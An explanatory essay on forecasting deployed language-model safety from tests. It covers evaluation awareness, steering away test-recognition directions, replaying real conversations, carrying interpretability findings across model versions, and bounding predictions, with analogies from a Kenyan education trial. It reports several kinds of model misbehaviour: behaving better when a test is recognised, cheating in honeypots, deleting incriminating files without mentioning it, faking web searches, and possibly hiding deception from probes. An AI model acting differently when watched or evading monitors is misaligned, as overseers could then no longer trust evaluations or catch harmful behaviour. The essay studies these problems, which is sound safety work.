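In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They gave separate copies of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real traffic. They also searched the model's original reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

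| Transcripts | Classified as an evaluation when asked | States that it is in an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as evaluations were largely from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

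The classifier labelled only about one of the 10,000 transcripts from the scheming tests as real. A researcher who reweighted these tests to match deployment would have to give that transcript about 95% of the total weight, leaving an effective sample size of 1.1. But the classifier's result shows only that the transcripts contain a cue that they are tests. A model can recognise a test when asked and still respond to it as it would to a real request.

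A model's written remarks about being tested are a less complete measure of whether it recognises tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this model mentioned being tested about 13% of the time, and notes that a model that recognises a test may have reason not to say so. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests or just mention them less often.

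Evaluation awareness has been rising in recent Anthropic models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that stated awareness was significantly higher than before and that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real usage, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools found signs that awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction, without which nobody can adjust the test results.

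### Telling the model that it is being tested

The simplest way to measure a cue's influence is to add it to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a honeypot, a scenario that gives a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls this quick experiment very tentative, and it covers only one scenario.

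In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different pattern in long tasks where agents meet warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Stating only that the agent was being evaluated had no significant effect, but stating the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, and correct and incorrect statements of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The two findings may be compatible, because the line in the Fable experiment also stated what the benchmark measured.

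All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Developers therefore can't assume that test results show a model at its best. A summary that records only whether a prompt looks like a test may also be too crude, since the effect can depend on what the model thinks the test is about.

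### What a test-awareness probe detects

Researchers have to find the representation of being tested before they can suppress it. As with steering vectors, they usually take the difference between a model's average activations on test prompts and on deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) did this for every layer of each model it studied, using prompts that Nguyen and colleagues had written for the purpose. It then checked how well each resulting direction separated testing from deployment in another dataset.

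The difference between two averages includes everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote deployment prompts in benchmark formats such as multiple choice, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. Giving deployment prompts an academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to format.

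After training on paired prompts that separated format from context, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten deployment prompts and still identified every casually worded test. But neither version of the probe flagged prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used in safety testing, as tests. Either the model doesn't distinguish those prompts from real use, or it does so using a cue that the probes don't detect.

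Researchers can also control for format by using the model's own statements. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained six of its ten probes to distinguish sentences in which a model first mentions being tested from sentences of matching length and format that don't mention it. Such probes may learn to detect talk about tests, which the model might represent differently from recognizing a test without saying so.

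### Suppressing the representation

The most detailed published experiment of this kind is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", including four that had become more active on misalignment tests during training. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt stated that the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second that it was talking with a user. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction at every token.

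| Test | Stated awareness without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 prompts on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Prompts on financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypot prompts, suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced stated awareness. Suppressing ten randomly chosen autoencoder features reduced it less and caused no misaligned actions, so a strong disturbance alone is not enough to produce the result. This control is less convincing for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the random features matched the chosen autoencoder features in size but not those four directions. The researchers also tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible without making the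 model incoherent. The 8–9% is the highest figure among the 14 directions, and most gave between 0% and 5%.

An earlier version, from before training ended, was more sensitive to suppression. Its rate of misaligned actions sometimes exceeded the unsteered rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11% on the honeypots. The final version never reached that level. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness but had also improved for other reasons.

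Later experiments have had mixed results. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Claude system card in which suppressing the "testing versus conversation" direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while other directions had much smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that suppression made the model cooperate more with human misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. It also reports that more awareness was associated with more misaligned behaviour across six steering conditions. The Sonnet 4.5 audits showed the opposite trend.

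### From suppression to a prediction about deployment

It is tempting to read the 8–9% as an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if the honeypot situations were real. That would be correct if three conditions held:

- The cue influences behaviour only through the suppressed direction.
- Suppressing the direction changes nothing else that matters.
- Steering gives the direction the value it would have on a real input.

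If any of them fails, the same experimental result is compatible with very different rates in deployment. The rates below are invented.

| Rate with suppression | What suppression did | Rate if the situation were real |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Removed the influence of the cue and nothing else | 8% |
| 8% | Removed only part of the influence | 20% |
| 8% | Left the model less able to think through the consequences | 0% |

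Anthropic's results give some reason to doubt all three conditions. Every direction affected what the model wrote about tests, but only some affected what it did, so recognition probably doesn't depend on a single direction. In one honeypot, suppressing the "testing versus conversation" direction made the model delete incriminating files without discussing the deletion in its reasoning. When the unsteered model misbehaves in such scenarios, it usually does discuss what it is doing. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have degraded the model's reasoning. The direction also fit the scenario poorly, because the model was following automated instructions, not talking with a user.

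The third condition is doubtful because steering subtracts a fixed amount at every token, whatever the activation was before. This can push the activation beyond any value it has in real use. Researchers could instead record the activation's values along the steering direction in real conversations, then set the activation along that direction to one of those values.

The claim that a direction represents being tested is itself a mechanistic finding. It may be established on only a few prompts, but it also has to hold on the prompts where researchers use it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) takes a method from Hua and colleagues, who defined the direction with 16 pairs of prompts, and applies it to six models on benchmarks and real conversations.

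Researchers can check suppression directly by comparing prompts with and without a known cue. In the Fable 5.2 experiment, the model cheated in 34% of runs without the extra line and in 7% with it. If suppression removes the line's influence, the model should cheat in about 34% of runs with the line too. A rate of 15% would mean that the direction misses part of the cue, and 60% would mean that the steering has some other effect as well. A rate near 34% would support using the direction for explicit announcements, though perhaps not for scenarios whose plots make them seem fake.

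Even without such a check, suppression can provide evidence that awareness matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the Sonnet 4.5 results are what one would expect if a feature for recognising tests influenced behaviour. Anthropic also found weak evidence of this without steering. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, the four features that had grown during training predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance, even among responses that didn't mention a test. These features explain only a small part of the variation.

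A null result is harder to interpret, since the model may recognise the test by a route the researchers did not suppress. Inputs that contain no cue that they are tests give better evidence that good behaviour will persist. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that awareness of being tested can't be the main reason for the model's better results, because the model also improved in parts of the evaluation that could easily have been real conversations.

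### Rewriting tests and replaying real conversations

Researchers can also remove the cue from the prompt instead of changing the activations. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a language model writes seven versions of each test prompt in the style of ordinary use, and a probe selects the one that looks most like deployment. This avoids the side effects of steering, but the result depends on what the probe detects. A probe that responds mainly to format may select a naturally formatted prompt whose story is still obviously contrived.

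Williams and colleagues instead build tests from real conversations with an existing model. They keep everything up to a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. The copies of GPT-5.2 that judged the transcripts classified 5.12% of these replays as evaluations, close to the 5.38% for real traffic. Replay therefore restores overlap between tests and real use for the kinds of request that already occur in the logs.

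Williams and colleagues used replays to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at how it had behaved after its release. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. Replay did better at predicting the direction of large changes. Across several GPT-5 releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction in 12 of them, while tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before got seven right.

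The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations and traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough for accurate predictions if the tools and other surroundings differ from those in deployment.

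These experiments measured behaviour, but a researcher can also replay each conversation with and without an ablation or steering vector to measure its effect. Unlike suppressing the model's representation of being tested, this doesn't require finding the direction that encodes it.

Replay is least useful for rare events. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. For agents, letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the matching version of the code and other records, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated transcript over the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

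Past incidents can supply realistic examples of rare failures. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after observing failures, then built new tests from them. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production.

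## When the deployed model is not the tested model

Williams and colleagues used the same model in their replays as in deployment, but differences in the surrounding software still caused most of their largest errors. Often the model changes too. By the time researchers have worked out how one version produces a behaviour, its developer may have trained it further, compressed it or replaced it.

### Changes of input and changes of mechanism

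Changes made between study and release either give the same network different inputs or alter how the network computes. Only changes to how it computes put a selection node, S, inside the network.

| Change | What differs | Where S points |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | The text before the user's message | The input |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Notes that the software adds to the prompt | The input |
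| Tools such as web search | The results, which return to the model as text | The input to the model's next step |
| Further fine-tuning | The weights in some or all layers | Internal activations, the output or both |
| Quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory | Most weights, each by a small amount | Internal activations and the output |
| A new version trained from scratch | Every weight and perhaps the architecture | Everything, and the old component may have no counterpart |

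When only the inputs change, researchers can run the model they studied on the new inputs, and methods for adjusting results to a different mix of inputs, such as reweighting, still apply. Reweighting can't correct for a change in the model's weights, because the old results describe a different function.

Some changes can count as either a change of input or a change of mechanism. If a product stores memories by updating the weights, memory is a change of mechanism. How a new tool is classified depends on the outcome being studied. Suppose a steering vector makes a research assistant check its sources more often. If the outcome is the assistant's next message, a new search engine changes only the input. If the outcome is whether the finished report is correct, the search engine helps produce that outcome, so S points at a mechanism outside the network.

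Quantization slightly changes nearly everything a model computes, which matters most when a decision is close. Suppose a model refuses whenever its score for refusing exceeds its score for complying, and rounding shifts the difference by at most 0.1. The model will still refuse a request if refusal led by 3 before quantization, but it may comply if refusal led by only 0.05. Jailbreak writers look for wordings that only just get past a model's refusals, so close decisions may be more common among attacks than in ordinary tests.

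### Contract teachers in Kenya

A trial in Kenya shows how a treatment can lose its effect when the institution around it changes, even if the people and the treatment stay the same. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) studied contract teachers, whom schools hire for a fixed term at much lower pay than civil servants. Earlier trials in several countries had found that contract teachers raised test scores.

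The researchers randomly divided 192 state schools into three equal groups. One group received no contract teacher, one received a teacher through the charity World Vision, and one received a teacher on the same terms through the government. The table gives the effects on test scores in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method of comparison | World Vision | Government | Difference |
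|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for earlier scores | 0.153 (0.109) | 0.124 (0.106) | 0.029 (0.119) |
| Adjusted for each school's earlier scores | 0.184 (0.088) | 0.021 (0.090) | 0.163 (0.095) |
| Each school compared with itself over time | 0.175 (0.091) | −0.022 (0.095) | 0.197 (0.094) |

Bold and colleagues prefer the adjusted figures because the government's schools happened to start with scores about 0.1 standard deviations higher than World Vision's. On those figures, the programme worked under World Vision and did almost nothing under the government. But the gap depends heavily on the adjustment, and in the second row it is just short of significant at the usual 5% level.

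Schools were randomly assigned to World Vision or the government, so reweighting World Vision's results by the pupils' characteristics would not have predicted the government's failure. The two employers were about equally successful at finding teachers and placing them in the right classes, and the teachers' recorded characteristics explained little of the gap in results.

The government's contract teachers may have had less reason to work hard than World Vision's because they expected to get permanent jobs anyway. Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union campaigned until they got permanent posts. The deal didn't cover teachers in the trial, but 38% of those working under the government said the union represented their interests, compared with 15% under World Vision. In government schools whose contract teachers had contact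 with the union, the programme's effect was about 0.29 standard deviations lower, while World Vision's schools showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap to the political backlash, but this part of their evidence is correlational.

In a selection diagram, the contract influences the teacher's expectations, which influence the teaching and then the scores. S points at the expectations to show that the way they form may differ between settings. The corresponding problem arises in a network when a steering vector stays the same but fine-tuning changes the later layers that respond to it.

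The best form of the contract also seemed to depend on the employer. The government's schools gained 0.53 standard deviations when officials hired the teachers, and World Vision's gained 0.81 when the schools hired them, in both cases with high pay and training for the committees that oversaw the teachers. Each combination covered only four schools, so these figures are very uncertain. Similarly, a developer should not assume that the layer and strength that work best for steering one version of a model will work best for the next.

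### The extrapolator's circle

World Vision's schools alone could not have shown how teachers would respond to a government contract. Researchers needed evidence from the government's schools, and with enough of it they would not have needed World Vision's results. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To justify applying a finding to a new setting, we have to know that the same mechanism operates there, but learning that from the new setting seems to make the original study redundant.

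One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that knowing less about the target makes this inference look more justified, because we know of fewer differences.

Steel's answer, proposed in *Models and mechanisms*, is comparative process tracing. The paper sets two requirements for any account of extrapolation. The account must explain how an inference can succeed despite causal differences between the model and the target, and how researchers can judge whether a model is suitable from limited information about the target. Comparative process tracing meets the second requirement because researchers compare only the stages of the mechanism that are likely to differ.

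Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds that grow on food. They cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and it would be unethical to run a trial to find out which of the two humans resemble. People exposed to aflatoxins have higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also have hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer.

Researchers compared how the poison acts in mice, rats and humans, stage by stage. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice broke down the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats the poison also bound to DNA and produced a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse, although they had not traced the whole process in humans.

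The method saves the most work when the mechanism has a bottleneck, a stage through which every influence on the outcome must pass. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) illustrates this with a chain from exposure to cancer. If a change in exposure still produces a change at the last bottleneck in the target, any differences at earlier stages haven't blocked the effect. Researchers can then conclude that exposure has some influence in the target without inspecting those stages, but they can't conclude how much.

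### Comparing two versions of a network

For someone with the new weights, the circle is mostly a problem of time and effort. The operator of the homework chatbot from an earlier section can add the stored refusal vector to version 3.2 and measure refusals. But repeating all the work behind the original explanation may take weeks, and the results would again cover only the inputs tested. Comparing selected stages can show which parts of that work need repeating.

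A sensible order would be:

1. Compare the weights. If the update changed only layers 20 and above, all activations before layer 20 are identical for the same input, and nobody needs to check them. Biologists never have this kind of certainty.
2. Add the stored vector after layer 14 in both versions, on the same prompts, and compare how the scores for the next token change. These scores are a bottleneck, since the network can influence its next word only through them.
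3. If the changes differ, compare the activations halfway between layer 14 and the output, then keep halving the range. With 16 layers to search, this takes four comparisons, provided that the difference persists once it appears.
4. Compare the ordinary activations along the vector's direction, without any intervention.
5. Compute the direction afresh in the new version and test it there.

The third step has to use all the activations after a layer, at every token. In an ordinary transformer, all information from earlier layers passes through these activations to reach later layers, but it can bypass a single direction or attention head. Two versions of a model may therefore match at one head and still differ in how they reach the answer.

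| What differs between the versions | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The effect of the stored vector on the next-token scores | Something changed between layer 14 and the output, or the intervention now starts from a different state |
| The ordinary activation along the direction | Earlier layers now write to it differently, so the effects of ablation and the thresholds of probes need measuring again |
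| The freshly computed direction | The model may represent the same thing in a different direction |
| The effect of removing a head from the circuit | Other heads may have taken over its role |

None of these differences alone shows that the mechanism has gone. Suppose an update to the three-neuron network from the first section doubles the activation Y₂ but halves the weight with which the output uses it:

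- Y₂ = ReLU(2x₂ − 2x₁)
- Z = ½Y₁ + ¼Y₂ + ½Y₃

The network still gives the same output for every input, but some old findings about Y₂ hold and others don't.

| Finding | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of setting Y₂ to 0 for (3, 5) | −1 | −1 |
| Effect of copying Y₂ from that version's (3, 5) run into its (5, 3) run | +1 | +1 |
| Effect of adding 2 to Y₂ for (3, 5) | +1 | +0.5 |
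| Gap between the numbers at which a probe for "Y₂ is above 3" responds | More than 3 | More than 1.5 |

The patch still works after an update because its value of Y₂ comes from the new version. The steering vector and the probe use stored numbers that suited the old scale, so after an update the same numbers can amount to a different intervention.

Researchers comparing the tested and deployed models should include prompts that resemble the new training data, where differences are most likely. For example, fine-tuning on medical conversations could change how a model responds to questions about drug doses without changing its answers about cooking.

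### Objections to comparative process tracing

Khosrowi argues that Steel's method works better for explaining past effects than for predicting new ones. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten contaminated food, so data existed on both exposure and cancer. But policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something their population has never experienced. For example, free bed nets may have reduced malaria in one region, but only because people hung them over their beds. If nobody in the next region has ever received a net, a survey of existing behaviour there can't show whether people would hang the nets up or use them for fishing.

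The new model's ordinary logs have the same limitation. A developer can avoid this by repeating the intervention on the new weights, but an outside auditor without those weights can't, so the objection fully applies to the auditor. Khosrowi's remedy includes studying parts of the mechanism separately, for instance by testing the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes. Similarly, an auditor might ask the developer for measurements from a few layers instead of all the weights.

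A second objection is that Steel's method requires knowing which stages are likely to differ. Toxicologists knew this from many earlier comparisons between species, though Khosrowi notes that Julian Reiss has questioned whether even the aflatoxin research escaped the circle. For networks, comparing files shows which weights changed, but a small change in an early layer can have large effects in later layers. Only studies of many updates could show which changes usually matter, and so far there are few such studies.

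Differences in measurement can also look like differences in mechanism. Some of the aflatoxin research compared human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, and Trott remarks that a sceptic would want rat cells in a dish too. Researchers comparing circuits can fix this more easily, by using the same prompts, search method and settings for both versions of the model.

An intervention can change the system it was meant to act on. In Kenya, the national hiring programme provoked the campaign that seems to have undermined it. Something similar could happen if a developer trained the next version of a model to score low on a probe for deception. Training might reduce deception, or it might only move the information about deception to a direction the probe doesn't measure. Comparing the two versions' deceptive behaviour without using the probe would help distinguish these outcomes.

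### What survives fine-tuning

Early results suggested that circuits survive fine-tuning well. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of facts such as which box holds the apple, and found that fine-tuning mainly strengthened the existing mechanism. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that after three passes through training data for the "greater than" task, GPT-2 Small's circuit resembled the one researchers had found in the original model, and an important attention head still attended to much the same places.

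In both cases, however, the model could already do the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of mathematical problem that their models initially did badly, such as finding the least common multiple of two numbers. They searched for a circuit at successive stages of fine-tuning, keeping the top 5% of connections each time. The circuit's components changed fairly little, while its connections changed at two to three times that rate in the three tasks they highlight. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the earliest layers changed least.

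Part of the contrast between components and connections may come from the method, because a component can stay in the circuit even if all but one of its connections change. Méloux and colleagues found that repeated searches of a single unchanged model produce different connections, so some of the apparent change is probably noise. But when Wang and colleagues gave more trainable parameters to the layers whose connections had changed most, accuracy improved by an average of 2.46% over the standard method, which suggests that the changes were not only noise.

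The circuits that Wang and colleagues found usually recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, both before and after fine-tuning. This shows that the search can find a good circuit in each version, but not that the original model's circuit still works after fine-tuning. Testing that requires running the original circuit in the fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning can also give a component a role it didn't have before. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) examined models trained to reason through mathematical problems before answering. Some attention heads were negligible in the original model but became critical after this training. A researcher who ablated them before the training would have correctly reported no effect, but that result would not have held for the released model. The paper attributes the contrast with Prakash and colleagues' findings to differences in the task and the training method.

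Together, these results suggest that old circuits are more likely to survive when fine-tuning refines a skill than when it teaches a new one. The evidence comes from a handful of models and mostly narrow tasks, so this pattern can help decide what to check first but can't replace checking.

### Features, probes and steering vectors

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to compare versions of a model, a practice called model diffing. They track which features change between stages of training. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes autoencoders as particularly effective for finding subtle changes that affect behaviour. The comparison works only if features found in one version still describe the other.

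Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda also considers how large each weight's inputs usually are. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested whether autoencoders trained on the original Gemma models still work on pruned ones, by measuring the share of variation in the pruned models' activations that the autoencoders failed to reproduce.

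| Model and share of weights removed | Original | After Wanda | After magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 50% | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 0.267 | 0.283 | 0.369 |

The autoencoders still worked well after Wanda pruning. With half the weights removed, the Gemma 3 autoencoder left only 2.4% of the variation unexplained. Magnitude pruning did more damage, reducing the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. The choice of compression method can therefore matter as much as the amount of compression.

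A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every feature kept its meaning or its effect on the output. A feature that responds to one token in 100,000 contributes almost nothing to the total variation, so it could disappear without visibly changing the reconstruction score. Many features that matter for safety are probably similarly rare.

Pruning is also only a rough guide to quantization, which keeps most weights but slightly changes their values. Direct evidence is harder to find for quantization, and for probes and steering vectors reused across model versions. The three-neuron example shows why a developer shouldn't assume that a probe or steering vector still works just because the model's behaviour looks the same. Only a few hundred labelled prompts are needed to check whether a probe's threshold has shifted substantially, and the same prompts can show whether a steering vector needs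 a different strength.

### When two models have the same mechanism

Fine-tuning usually keeps the architecture, so a researcher can look for the same head in both versions, but this doesn't work for a model trained from scratch. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two heads that track noun phrases in layer 4 of a small model. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect the heads with the same numbers to track noun phrases after retraining. Any claim that carries over has to be more general than one about specific numbered heads.

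Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which mechanisms in different models might correspond.

| Axis | What the models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The mechanism appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It occupies similar layers, counted from the start or relative to the model's depth |
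| Relational | It connects to other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | It has a similar geometry in the weights or activations |

As a test, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token. The study covered Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size that differed only in their random starting point. In nearly all of them, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their positions varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

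Timing is the least useful of these similarities for most people who rely on a finding, because developers rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training. Trott also measured only where heads attended, and acknowledges not testing what they contributed to the output. In the bracket models described earlier, heads that attended to violations of the nesting rule could still work against that rule.

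Trott answers several objections. One is that the example is too easy, since the heads are simple and the models closely related. Trott replies that a theory of generalization should at least work here before anyone tries it on harder cases. Another is that function alone determines whether two circuits are the same. Trott agrees that only the functional axis is strictly necessary, but thinks agreement on the other axes strengthens the case. A third is that few models come with multiple training runs. Trott replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to study.

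Trott argues that interpretability researchers mostly hope for findings that apply to many models, and that without them they would have to start again with every important release. Some researchers may want only to understand one model, and for them generalization isn't a concern.

The most important objection for deployment is that automated tools may soon make it easy to analyse each new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how models differ. This defends the theory well as science, but a developer who can easily repeat an analysis on the released weights should do so instead of relying on the model's resemblance to an older one. The developer would still need the functional axis to interpret the result, because different heads can implement the same mechanism.

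## Bounding the prediction when transport is only partly licensed

When a developer can neither meet every condition for transport nor repeat the experiment in deployment, the tests may still rule out most values of the effect. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions narrow the answer to a range rather than a single value.

### Worst-case bounds

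In the refusal example from an earlier section, ablating a direction lowered the refusal rate by an average of 0.215 once the test prompts had the same mix as deployment. Suppose that this figure covers only 90% of deployment. In the other 10% the model uses tools such as web search, and the tests contained no transcripts of that kind. A refusal rate can't fall or rise by more than 1, so the average drop over all of deployment lies between

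0.9 × 0.215 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.0935 and 0.9 × 0.215 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2935.

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind, which assume nothing about the missing cases. Melody Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, notes that Manski's method for people who drop out of a study also works for people the study could never have included, but that the range tends to be extremely wide when there are many such people. Here the width of the range is twice the untested share, π. The drop is certainly positive as long as (1 − π) × 0.215 is greater than π, which holds for π up to about 17.7%.

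Extra information about the tool-using transcripts narrows the range.

| What the researcher adds | Drop on tool-using transcripts | Average drop in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 to 1 | 0.0935 to 0.2935 |
| The ablation doesn't raise the refusal rate there | 0 to 1 | 0.1935 to 0.2935 |
| The intact model refuses 80% of these requests | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.1735 to 0.2735 |
| Both | 0 to 0.8 | 0.1935 to 0.2735 |

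The 80% figure can come from ordinary logs, without any intervention. It limits the possible increase, because a model that already refuses 80% of requests can refuse at most another 20%. The assumption in the second row is harder to defend. In the bracket models described earlier, the same ablation lowered accuracy in some models and raised it in others, so researchers can't assume the direction of an effect.

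Logged activations can also narrow the bounds, because setting an activation to the value it already has changes nothing. Suppose the researcher had ablated a single ReLU neuron by setting it to zero, with the same average effect of 0.215. If the neuron is already at zero on every token in 60% of the tool-using transcripts, ablating it has no effect on those transcripts. The average drop in deployment then lies between 0.1535 and 0.2335.

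All these ranges assume that the drop on the covered prompts is exactly 0.215. If the tests show only that it is at least 0.165, the lower end of the first range falls from 0.0935 to 0.0485.

### Sensitivity analysis

A researcher can calculate what effects the untested inputs would need to have to change the conclusion, instead of assuming the worst case. For the ablation, the average drop would disappear if those inputs had the following effects.

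| Untested share of deployment | Drop on untested inputs that would cancel the rest |
|---|---|
| 10% | −1.94, which is impossible |
| 20% | −0.86 |
| 30% | −0.50 |
| 50% | −0.22 |

With a 20% share, the ablation would have to raise the refusal rate on untested inputs by 86 points, which is possible only if the intact model refuses at most 14% of them.

Huang applied a similar analysis to a cash-transfer programme in Northern Uganda. The experiment included only people whose grant applications had passed a screening, so it couldn't show how the money would affect people without the initiative or connections to apply successfully. The grants raised vocational training by 337 hours in the experiment. Weighting the participants by traits such as age and education, to match the wider population, lowered the estimate to 207 hours.

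Huang measures how sensitive such an estimate is with a robustness value, which was 0.37 for training. The estimated effect would fall to zero if 37% of the population had no counterpart in the experiment and membership of that group explained 37% of the variation in individual effects. For cash earnings the value was 0.18, and the estimate was already weak, at 7,220 Ugandan shillings with a standard error of 7,140. Huang also has to set an upper limit on the variation in individual effects, but a researcher studying a network can measure that variation directly on the tested prompts.

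An effect modifier that nobody recorded can cause an error even if the tests cover every kind of input. Suppose the ablation's effect is larger by γ on prompts with some unrecorded feature than on otherwise similar prompts without it. If the feature's share differs by δ between the weighted tests and deployment, the error in the average is

γ × δ.

Recorded features give a rough idea of how much error an unrecorded one might cause. The effect was 0.40 larger on short prompts than on long ones, and the share of short prompts fell by 50 percentage points between tests and deployment, so ignoring length caused an error of 0.20. An unrecorded feature would therefore have to matter slightly more than length to cancel the remaining drop of 0.215. This is some reassurance, but the features that researchers think to record aren't always the most important ones. In Bangladesh, a benchmark based on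 children's ages and weights would have revealed little about how much it mattered who controlled the food.

### Partial transportability

A selection diagram can narrow a worst-case range, because a mechanism that is the same in tests and deployment can't take its worst possible form. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general method for calculating the bound. The method needs data from one or more sources, selection diagrams that mark where each source may differ from the target, and a quantity to bound, such as a classifier's error rate. The bound is the highest value of that quantity in any target that fits both the data and the diagrams. It is tight, meaning that no smaller value would be a safe bound without further assumptions.

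There are infinitely many causal models to consider, but for variables with few values the problem is finite. Hidden causes of a variable matter only through the function they select. If x influences y and both are 0 or 1, there are just four possible functions for y: always 0, always 1, the same as x, or the opposite of x. Eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value of x and a function for y, therefore describe any such model. The calculation then looks for the probabilities that make the error in the target as large as possible, subject to two constraints:

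- The model for each source has to reproduce that source's data.
- If S doesn't point at a variable, the source and the target have to use the same mix of functions for it.

The number of functions grows very quickly, and a variable with five binary causes has about 4.3 billion. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism with a small neural network, and networks for the same mechanism share their weights. They first use the source data to learn the parts that carry over exactly, then adjust the others to make the error as large as possible while still fitting the data.

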